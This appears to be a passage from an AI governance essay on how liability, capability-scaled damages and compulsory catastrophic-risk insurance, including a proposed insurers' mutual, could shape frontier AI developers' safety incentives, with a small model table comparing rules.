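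The effect of liability, like that of a tax on actual harm, depends partly on what companies believe about their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most willing to release dangerous models may be the ones that wrongly think their models are safe. A company may also avoid investigating a danger because its records could later help a plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues recommend regulation as the main protection, with liability as a supplement.

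Whether liability adds anything to a safety floor also depends on how courts treat compliance. By default, complying with regulations is evidence that an American company took reasonable care, but it doesn't rule out liability. If a law protected every company that met the floor from lawsuits, the more dangerous developers would lose the incentive to go beyond it, and that incentive is the main benefit of Shavell's combination of a floor and liability.

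The parties in Shavell's model choose only how careful to be, but AI developers also choose how capable a system to build, so liability may not stop them from responding to safety gains by building more capable systems. Suppose companies and courts survive the disaster in the three-developer example, and a developer that alone causes it must pay damages worth one unit of utility. This has the same effect as adding 1 to the developer's $k$, so each developer wants one unit less capability. The table compares the chance of avoiding disaster under this rule and the others.

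| Rule | Original safety work | Everyone's $S$ at least 4 | Everyone's $S$ equal to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Capability cap of 2 | 13.5% | 22.3% | 47.2% |
| Risk cap requiring 61% from each | 22.3% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Fixed damages of 1 | 22.3% | 13.5% | 8.2% |

At first, liability works as well as the risk cap. But it restrains developers by giving them more to lose, and safety improvements weaken that restraint. Fixed damages also matter less as the prize for success grows.

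Damages that rise with a system's capability would work better. If a developer with $k = 0$ loses one unit of utility in damages for each unit of capability, its chance of avoiding disaster is about 73 percent whatever $S$ is, compared with 37 percent without liability. But once damages exceed everything a company owns, the company can't lose any more by building a more capable system.

### Compulsory insurance

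A government can make companies face larger damages by requiring them to insure against harm they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with \$100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing \$1 million of harm. The expected harm is \$10,000, but without insurance this person expects to pay only \$1,000. If the law requires \$500,000 of coverage, an insurer that breaks even will charge a premium of \$5,000.

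The premium can also reward care. Reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person \$100 on average, but it cuts the premium on \$500,000 of coverage by \$500. The law requires everyone to carry the same coverage, but safer parties pay less for it, so a uniform rule can still produce different incentives.

This requires insurers to observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, a careless customer pays the same premium as a careful one, and the insurer covers most of the damage. The premium also leaves the customer with fewer assets to lose. Shavell finds that it may then be better to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets instead.

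Requiring minimum assets or liability insurance can exclude companies that should be allowed to operate. A small developer may be unable to afford a premium even if its product would do more good than harm. For that reason, Shavell concludes that the best minimum for assets is lower than the full harm. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* finds that it may be best to ban everyone who couldn't pay in full if parties control the size of a harm but not its likelihood. AI developers control both, since safeguards can prevent an accident and restricted access can limit its size.

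Requiring insurance will make AI safer only if insurers prevent more harm than the coverage encourages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this is possible for frontier AI, but unlikely without government intervention. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer. He notes that insurers in other industries have audited companies, paid for safety research and refused to cover companies that ignored their standards. In other cases, insurers have underpriced coverage to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance.

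Trout proposes a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, the few leading developers would buy this cover from one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, since that would leave the risk inside the company.

Developers in a mutual would share losses, so each would have a reason to care about the others' safeguards. With only one insurer, a careless developer couldn't shop around for a more lenient one. But a new company would need cover from an insurer owned by its competitors, and they could keep it out by charging too much. The government would therefore have to supervise the mutual's prices closely, which would bring back part of the information problem that insurance was meant to solve.

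Catastrophic risk is also hard to price without a record of past losses. An insurer that greatly underestimates a rare risk may collect premiums for years before discovering the mistake. It is no better placed to estimate such risks than the assessors who would enforce a risk cap, though it does have its own money at stake.

Insurers also usually limit their payouts, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and may be unable to insure some AI risks. If a developer could cause \$1 trillion of harm and has a \$10 billion policy, its premium reflects only 1 percent of the expected harm. The United States has required insurance for civilian nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which shows that a government can create an insurance market for an unusually dangerous industry. An insurer could demand precautions against smaller disasters that would also help against larger ones, such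 as better containment of models during tests. But it would have no financial reason to pay for protection that matters only in a disaster too large for its policy to cover.
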